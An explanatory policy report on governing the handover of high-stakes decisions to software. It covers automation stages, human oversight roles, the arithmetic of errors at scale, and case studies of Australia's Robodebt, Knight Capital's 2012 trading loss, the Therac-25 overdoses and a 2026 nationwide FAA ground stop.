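# Governing the Handover of High-Stakes Decisions from People to AI: Software Failures, Cyberattacks and Natural Disasters

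## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or produces the output on which a decision mainly rests. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for organisations by Australia's Gradient Institute, gave examples of their use in lending, insurance, hiring, parole and sentencing scores, and the running of social services. Software also trades securities, drives taxis, helps to balance power grids and guides weapons.

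Handing a decision to a machine is a form of automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design requirements from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines the term as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. The definition does not specify how much of a decision the machine takes over. Most decisions consist of several functions, and an organisation can give some of them to software while its staff keep the rest.

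### The four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. An older approach, still influential, ranks automation on a single scale of ten levels, with the person having less control at each higher level. Designers can use the four-stage model to consider which functions to automate, and how far.

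When a tenant loses hours at work and applies to a public agency for help with her rent, the agency can automate each stage of handling her application a little or a lot.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A clerk asks for payslips and the lease | Software draws earnings from tax records |
| Analysing it | The clerk works out her monthly income | Software calculates income and scores the claim for likely error |
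| Choosing | The clerk grants the claim, refuses it or asks for more evidence | Software picks one of these outcomes |
| Acting | The clerk orders the payment and writes the letter | Software pays, or sends the refusal |

The handover can also be partial. At the choosing stage, software might list the options, recommend one, or act on its recommendation unless the clerk objects within a day.

Two agencies can each be "half automated" in very different ways. One might use software to gather and analyse the information but leave the choice to a clerk, while the other has clerks collect and read the documents and software make the choice. If the earnings record in the first agency counts one wage twice, the clerk sees an applicant who earns too much and may well refuse her on grounds that look sound on the screen. The clerk made the choice, but the software determined what the clerk knew. The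 fact that a person made the final choice is therefore not enough by itself to show who judged the case, and statutes differ on when such a decision counts as automated.

Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who once read payslips now checks a score produced by a machine, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

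### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

The software in the rent example could be any of three quite different kinds. The first is a fixed-rule program, which applies rules that people wrote, such as to pay if income is below one figure and savings are below another. The rules may be numerous, badly drafted or wrong, but an auditor can read them and trace a refusal to the line that caused it.

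A learned model gets its rules from past cases. Caetano and colleagues use the example of a bank loan. Developers run a machine learning algorithm on the transaction records of customers who did and did not repay. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment and outputs a second algorithm, the model. When a new customer applies, the model uses that customer's transactions to estimate the probability of repayment. The bank's system then turns that probability into a decision based on the bank's goals.

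People set some parts of the bank's lending decision, and the model learns others from data. Suppose the bank gains $200 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,800 on one that is not. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected gain is 200p − 1,800(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.9. Managers chose the aim and accountants supplied the two sums, so others can check how the 0.9 cut-off was reached. But the model estimates p for each applicant, and nobody wrote down which spending habits should count against her.

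An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. An agent given the rent claim could open the tenant's email, look up her earnings, find a gap, write to her employer, read the reply and then change her record. It repeats the four stages many times because each action brings in new information. Its developers do not fix the sequence of actions in advance, so what the agent can do to the tenant depends heavily on its accounts and permissions. An agent that can only read records cannot stop a payment, even if its reasoning is poor.

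Real systems mix these types. An agency may combine a learned score with fixed rules about who qualifies, and an AI agent may use both.

### Delegation

Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide or act on behalf of a person or institution that remains answerable. Caetano and colleagues point out that a delegate in the legal sense receives the original decision maker's legal authority, which an algorithm cannot do because it is not a legal subject. When an agency lets software refuse rent claims, the refusals are still the agency's decisions, and it remains answerable for them.

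The route by which instructions reach the tenant does change. In an ordinary organisation, as the same guide describes it, the board sets strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion where the rules are silent. With a learned model, managers state an objective to developers, who encode it, and the machine generates and executes the detailed rules. Managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as the software needs, and the developers may not know the business. A clerk told to "cut overpayments" will probably understand that the agency does not want to refuse valid claims to get there, but a model trained on that target alone has no such understanding.

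Supervision also gets harder. Auditors are used to asking staff why they did something, and a system that keeps no record of its reasons gives them little to examine. Caetano and colleagues accept, however, that human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, and that an organisation that never measures them may not know how good they are.

This report is about high-stakes decisions, where an error can cause serious, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm. A decision about one tenant's rent support can be high-stakes, because if she is wrongly refused, she may lose her home before anyone corrects the mistake. An error of a few dollars can also cause widespread harm if the same software repeats it in every claim in the country.

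### Where people stand, and what happens when the system stops

A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each decision before it takes effect, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example of each from clinical trials. In the first, software screens patients for a trial and a researcher reviews its selections, considering each patient's health and medical history. In the second, software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes to a person the ones it cannot handle, such as those where the effect may have been serious.

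In the second arrangement, if the person sees only the cases that the software flags, no one reviews a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence and therefore does not flag.

Kandikatla and Radeljić add a third position, *human in command*, in which people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. At the rent agency, this would be the director who decides whether software may refuse claims at all and can withdraw that permission. Their framework assigns a human in the loop to high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop to low-risk ones. This is a sensible default, but it often fails when decisions must be made quickly. Nobody can approve each movement of a car's brakes, for example, and Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delay and can get in the way in a medical emergency.

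A safe state is the condition a system is designed to enter when it can no longer work reliably, such as stopping or handing over to a person. A fallback is another way of making the decision, manual or automatic, when the main system is unavailable or no longer trusted. The safe state limits the damage until the fallback can start making decisions. Which state is safe depends on the decision. Stopping at the kerb is usually safe for a self-driving car, but a benefits system that stops paying leaves people without rent money. Its safe state might be to keep paying last month's amount, and its fallback might be to have clerks process claims by hand, provided the agency still has clerks who know how.

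### How far the handover has gone in 2026

People hand over all four stages to a driverless taxi. Its sensors gather information, and its software interprets the scene, chooses a path, and steers and brakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By spring 2026 it provided 500,000, according to a company post reported by Oh (2026) in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It operated in 15 US cities at the end of October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). California's Public Utilities Commission recorded 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

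People are still partly involved. A 2026 report on remote assistance by US Senator Markey's office describes staff who give approvals or clarifications when a car encounters a confusing situation, while the driving system remains responsible for the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person to about 43 vehicles, though not all of the vehicles will be on the road at once. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or roughly one every 200 miles. He also gives the rate as 4 stops per 100 rides, but this does not mean that 96 rides in 100 went without help, because almost half the miles had no passenger aboard and one ride can include several stops.

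Neither of the usual labels fits this arrangement well. Remote staff do not approve each manoeuvre, and at those ratios they can hardly watch each car. They advise at the stages of analysis and choice in a small number of hard moments, and the car still acts. How much their advice affects what the car does is disputed. Every company that answered Senator Markey's questions claimed that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office notes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim. Human control over the whole service is clearer, because people decide where the software may drive. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it at the end of July.

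In other fields the handover is often partial, and volumes are harder to establish. The 2022 list by Caetano and colleagues records uses without saying what share of decisions they cover. It does help to show which stages are at issue:

- In hiring, software that scores applicants performs the analysis. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 applications, the software has in effect chosen to reject the other 480.
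- In insurance, software that sets a price or decides who gets cover makes the choice. With claims, a tool that sorts files for a human adjuster stays at the analysis stage, and one that pays small claims outright performs all four.
- A trading program can read prices, forecast a movement, choose an order and send it to the exchange faster than a person could read the screen. People act beforehand, when they set limits on what the program may buy or lose.
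- A company's AI agent may draft a refund for an employee to approve, which leaves the final choice and the action with a person, or it may hold the authority to pay the refund itself. The model inside can be identical in both cases.

### What governance covers

A delegated decision is governed by the laws, standards, internal rules and technical limits that determine who may delegate what, under which checks, and who is accountable. For the rent claim, a law could require that only a human officer can refuse it. A standard could specify how to test the scoring software before use. An internal rule could require a manager's signature before anyone changes the score that triggers an investigation. A technical limit could prevent the software's account from stopping payments, even when staff forget the written rules. Driverless taxis already operate under a similar mixture. Hubbard reports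 that California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026, and the company decides how quickly to use that permission.

Who answers for a decision is the hardest part to settle, because several parties usually contributed to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) separates responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). In the rent case, each of these may fall to a different party. The company that built the scoring software (the provider) is the one able to correct it. The agency that uses the software (the deployer) owes the tenant a proper decision. The manager who saw complaints rise and left the system running had the chance to prevent the harm.

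The same study surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad risks from AI. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey did not cover delegated decisions specifically, so it is only suggestive here, but the tenant is in much the same position because she bears the consequences of an error in software she did not choose and cannot inspect.

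## Why automated high-stakes decisions need governance

An agency that automates decisions on rent claims may need stricter governance than before, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than its clerks did. This is because automation changes how fast mistakes accumulate, how many cases a single fault affects, how long the mistakes last and who bears the consequences.

### Speed and volume

A clerk who misreads a rule on Monday may wrongly refuse two or three tenants before a colleague notices. Software with the same misreading built in refuses every tenant to whom the rule applies, and it keeps working overnight. A short formula gives the size of the damage:

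uncorrected wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × days until detection

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a check stops before they do harm. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 a day. Staff catch 30% of those, so 70 take effect. If nobody notices the problem for 20 days, 1,400 wrong decisions take effect.

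Because the factors multiply, the agency can halve the damage by cutting the error rate to 0.5% or by finding the problem in 10 days. It could also raise the catch rate from 30% to 65%, but that gets expensive at this volume. At five minutes a file, reading all 10,000 decisions takes more than 800 hours every day, or about 110 full-time staff.

A clerk who decides 40 claims a day and gets 5% of them wrong would, with the same checks and the same delay, leave 40 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 28 errors uncorrected. That is a fiftieth of the software's total, even though the clerk's error rate is five times as high. But the agency would need 250 such clerks to process the same number of claims, and together they would leave 7,000 errors uncorrected, five times as many as the software.

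### One fault, many wrong decisions

The average number of errors per day doesn't show how much that number varies. If each of the 10,000 daily decisions independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the number of errors per day has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If instead a single shared fault has a 1% chance each day of making every decision wrong, and there are no other errors, the mean is still 100, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

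| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong per day | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | About 10 | About 995 |
| Ordinary day | Roughly 70 to 130 wrong | None wrong |
| Worst day | A little over 130 wrong | All 10,000 wrong |
| Chance of a day with every decision wrong, within 100 days | Practically nil | 63% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise both systems as 99% accurate. An auditor who samples the second one on an ordinary day will find nothing wrong with it. An appeals office staffed for 100 mistakes a day will be overwhelmed on the day it gets 10,000.

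Most real systems fall between these extremes. If each of n decisions has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). In this example, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

Clerks who all work from the same bad manual can share a fault too, but they read it differently, and some will query a result that looks absurd. Caetano and colleagues count this everyday discretion as one of an organisation's controls, and point out that it disappears when a machine deals with the customer. However, engineers can correct a shared software fault in one place and rerun every case, provided the agency kept the records.

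The same problem can arise across organisations that share infrastructure or buy the same model. If every landlord in a city uses one screening product, a tenant it wrongly scores as a bad risk has nowhere else to apply. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, discuss this as *algorithmic monoculture*, where reliance on one algorithm can leave society worse off even though it improves each user's individual decisions. They focus on people who take advice from chatbots, and accept that nobody yet knows how often such advice replaces a person's judgement and that varied models or sceptical users could weaken the effect.

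### From a failure to a loss

Few organisations measure how likely a failure is to get past their checks. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, make that probability a separate term in the expected loss from a decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, where A runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it happens. The equation follows from probability theory if harm comes only from failures and the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. If, in addition, every wrong output that takes effect does harm, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a wrong output takes effect, which is 1 minus the catch rate.

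Srivastava and Sah define A as the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they detect a failure. A system that staff can stop in a second therefore still scores high if they would need weeks to notice a failure.

Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average loss of $50,000 when harm occurs. With almost no human review, 85% of failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. If reviewers let only 15% of failures through, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month. Review costing $100,000 a month would therefore save $1.05 million a month, about ten times its cost, with no change to the model's accuracy.

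Those inputs are invented, and the most important is the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation of the framework to future work. They estimate that a credible test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments the incidents came from.

The assumptions also need care. Srivastava and Sah concede that heavy automation may discourage testing, as it may have done at Knight Capital, a US broker that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. An expected value does not distinguish between the two columns of the table above. A system can also do harm while working exactly as specified, and the equation captures this only if "failure" includes bad rules as well as malfunctions.

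### Why errors last, and who pays for them

How soon anyone detects an error depends on who can see it. When an agency writes to a tenant that her income is above the limit, she cannot tell that the software counted one wage twice. If a learned model produced the result, even the agency's staff may not be able to explain it to her. She has to contest the result without knowing how the agency reached it.

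Even when the error is visible, it may be unclear who should act. The provider can blame the agency's settings, the agency can blame the product, and the clerk can say that the computer decided. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *moral outsourcing* for attributing harmful outcomes to the algorithm. It adds that a human overseer without training or authority may worsen the problem by making the decision seem more legitimate than it is.

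Meanwhile, the party best placed to fix the error may lose little by waiting. The bank in the earlier loan example set its cut-off by weighing only its own gains and losses, and ignored the harm to reliable applicants it refuses, who may lose a house purchase as a result. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a form of moral hazard when those who can reduce a risk are not those who suffer from it.

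Reversal is also slow. Back payment does not restore a lost tenancy, and an agency that has dismissed its clerks cannot quickly return to manual processing. Eguiluz and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge wrote of technology that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become difficult. Eguiluz and colleagues take this as a reason to regulate early, but it is also a reason for caution, because a legislature that acts early has to guess which harms will matter.

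### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and did most of its harm by working as its designers intended. The Department of Human Services built it, without machine learning, to recover social security payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages.

The department had looked for such cases before. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office, then selected the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

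Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The system directed people to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the period under review, which could be a whole financial year. If that average was higher than a person could earn on full benefits, the system raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

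For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and truthfully declare no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Her employer would report $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The resulting debt would be false even though the arithmetic is correct, because the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

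The department planned 866,857 of these reviews over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as its officers had handled. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most would not respond. Some recipients had moved house since claiming. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. The software also had bugs that sometimes deleted declared income or counted an employer twice, but fixing them would not have removed the averaging.

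Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the launch, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that income would be assessed the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism. That April, the Ombudsman, who investigates government administration, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry, and it cleared four other people. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The scheme resumed, and ended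 only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

Robodebt shows that the formula at the start of this section should count the days until the errors stop, rather than the days until detection. Government lawyers had spotted the flaw before the first letter went out, so "days until detection" would be zero, but the decision to stop came nearly five years after their warning.

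*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, was twice targeted for a debt of more than A$14,000. It also reports that some people went without food and that some took their own lives.

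Compensation came in two rounds. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the court approved that sum, including legal costs, in June 2021, and the government consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. Two group members challenged the settlement in 2024 because the Royal Commission had since obtained evidence that the claimants and their lawyers had never seen. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, with no admission of liability. Group members would receive either a fixed payment of between $350 and $1,750 or an individual assessment with up to $50,000 for personal injury.

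The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, an average of $3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, some 13 years after the pilots. The New Daily puts the government's total cost above $2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

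The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. An outside expert who compared the averaging rule with the statute could have found the conflict before any debt notices were sent.

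### The case for light regulation

People make bad decisions too, and software may make better ones. In *Automated decision-making* (Parliament of Australia), a Senate committee cites automation's potential to make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent. Even the Robodebt commissioner, quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, accepted that automation "done well" could improve consistency, accuracy and transparency. Delaying such software can also harm people. In the earlier example, 250 clerks left 7,000 errors uncorrected where the software left 1,400, so a regulator who held up the software for 20 days would be responsible for 5,600 extra uncorrected errors.

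This argument succeeds when somebody has measured the error rates of both people and the automated system on comparable cases, and has looked at the worst days as well as the average. Robodebt would have failed that test because it was less accurate than the slower method it replaced.

Driverless taxis come much closer to passing it. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's record up to January 2025 with estimated human crash rates in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

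Waymo's own researchers led the study, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure has a wide margin of error. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one over the same distance. The data predate much of Waymo's expansion. Still, differences this large are hard to attribute to these limitations alone, and they are a strong argument against any rule requiring a human driver in every car.

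Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence that driverless cars need little regulation. The company achieved it in selected areas, with remote staff on call and, in California, under state permits. An average over past miles also cannot rule out a shared fault, which a single software update could introduce in thousands of vehicles on the same day.

Another argument against new rules is that existing law already covers the harm, so they would mostly add cost. Laws on negligence, discrimination and lawful administration apply whatever tool an organisation uses, and Australia needed no AI statute to make Robodebt unlawful. Eguiluz and colleagues quote the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". They respond with the example of aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in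 29 million in recent years as regulation tightened. Aircraft and engines also improved over those decades, so regulation does not explain the whole fall in accidents, but it plainly did not prevent the improvement.

Robodebt shows how slowly existing law can work. Income averaging had no legal basis from the start, yet it continued for four years. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. A defender of light regulation can fairly blame much of the delay on officials who misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman, rather than on software. But that deception does not explain why the scheme reached so many people. Under the old process, a compliance officer contacted each person before raising a debt, and those conversations also served as a check. Averaging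 was already unlawful, so the main gap in the law was the lack of any duty to show outsiders how the system worked before it was used on hundreds of thousands of people.

Providers lose customers over their errors when the people harmed can see those errors and go elsewhere. A taxi passenger can switch companies, but a pedestrian hit by a taxi has no such choice, even though the crash is visible and the operator is easy to identify. A benefit claimant has to deal with a single agency and may never learn that an error occurred. Firms do not always make up for this missing market pressure with their own controls. Caetano and colleagues concluded from discussions with risk and compliance practitioners that many organisations have tacit incentives to under-report risk.

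Insurance could fill part of the gap, since an insurer that pays for failures has reason to demand safeguards. Insurance works best when losses are frequent and independent. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, can hold enough money for 130 claims and almost never run short. If all 10,000 customers depend on one model, and there is a 1% chance that a shared fault causes them all to claim, the average is still 100 claims, but the insurer must be able to pay 10,000 at once. It will probably cap or exclude that cover. Srivastava and Sah suggest pricing policies by the probability that a failure leads to harm, but insurers do not yet have the data to estimate it. Public agencies may have no outside insurer, and taxpayers covered the bill for Robodebt.

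## How software faults become wrong decisions

A software fault can sit in a system for years without producing a wrong decision. It does harm only when an update, a new piece of equipment, an unusual sequence of keystrokes or something similar makes the program run the faulty part. Until then the system passes its tests, and its owners have more reason to trust it every year.

### Old code woken by an update

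On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders that no customer had placed. Its order router, SMARS, was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The resulting fault had no effect for seven years.

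In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

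When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up, but it was in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. While the router kept trading, the technology team searched for the fault and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Undoing an update is a common response when a system fails after one, but here it meant that the old code read the flag on those servers too, and they began sending unwanted orders.

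In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. It eventually lost more than $460 million (the often-quoted $440 million was its own early estimate). The trades also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in each.

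The failure required an old function, a missing counter, a reused flag and a forgotten server, and no single test covered all four. More testing of the new code would not have helped, because that code worked. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also had no automatic limit to shut off the router, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

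Knight had some warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data on a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the later fault had cost.

### A fault that only fast typists could trigger

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the US and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files.

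The machine could treat a patient in either electron mode or X-ray mode, and each needed a different set-up. An operator typed the prescription at a console outside the treatment room. One part of the program set the beam, while another part moved the equipment that sits in the beam's path. Setting the beam's magnets took about eight seconds. If the operator changed the mode during that time, the program could move the equipment to suit the new mode but leave the beam set for the old one. The software did not check that the two matched.

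On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electron and moved quickly through the remaining fields. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain, and a dose far below the one she had requested. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient, who died within three weeks.

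After the first of these accidents, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that the error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Testers who worked slowly and carefully were therefore least likely to find it. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first serious accident, and operators got faster with practice.

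The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington state, had a different cause. During set-up the program repeatedly added one to a number stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255. The program checked the position of the equipment in the beam's path only if this number was not zero. On every 256th pass the number rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose happened because the operator pressed the "set" button just as the number rolled over. If a tester's button press is equally likely to fall on any pass, the chance of missing the fault in 100 attempts is (255/256)^100, or about 68%.

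AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. Trouble-free use could not have justified it either. If 500 patients in a row suffer no overdose, and each faces the same independent risk, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 0.6% per patient. That limit is more than a million times AECL's figure, and it doesn't allow for changes in how operators type as they gain practice.

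An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class of students began experimenting with the console, but it never endangered a patient, because separate hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of those circuits in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The comparison is unusually good evidence for independent safeguards, because the same fault killed patients only in the newer machine. Designers have not fully applied this lesson. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

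The overdoses continued partly because each hospital knew only about its own case. In February 1986, AECL told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar incidents, although AECL already knew about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. US and Canadian regulators advised against routine use of the machine in February 1987, 20 months after the first accident.

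Leveson and Turner found that most accidents involving computers came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors of this kind. In these cases, programmers correctly build what was specified, but the specification omits a condition or handles it badly. Better testing against the specification does not catch such flaws. Robodebt is an example, because its averaging rule was wrong however well anyone coded it.

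### A configuration change that spreads

Equipment can also cause a failure when each piece works as its maker intended. On 13 November 2026, the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router on the US air traffic control data network, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts then hit the network every 4 to 5 seconds. These attempts destabilised older equipment and disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the country's 22 en route control centres, which handle traffic between airports.

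The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. and resumed them at 8:15. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could keep talking to aircraft and tracking them. Halting departures was a safe state that people chose, and it worked, but it was very disruptive. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) put the total above 18,000.

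The root cause was still under investigation when the FAA issued its statement, which reported no indication of a cyberattack. The companies involved have since given accounts that differ mainly over who was at fault:

- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre, as Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported.
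- Cisco, which made the older routers, found that L3Harris had installed new ones with a broadcasting feature switched on at the edge of the network, when such routers belong nearer its centre. This comes from a Cisco report seen by the newspaper in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, the maker of the new routers, maintained that its device worked as the installer had configured it.

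FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the fibre line the technician was trying to connect had a fault the technician did not know about. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that a configuration error at El Dorado and inadequate monitoring had both contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Duffy has also asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

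These accounts could all be partly right, even though the companies dispute them. The failure may have required a router with the wrong setting, a faulty line and old equipment that could not absorb the traffic. But every company has money at stake, and so does the government, which wants Congress to pay for a replacement network. The inspector general's findings will therefore deserve more weight than their accounts.

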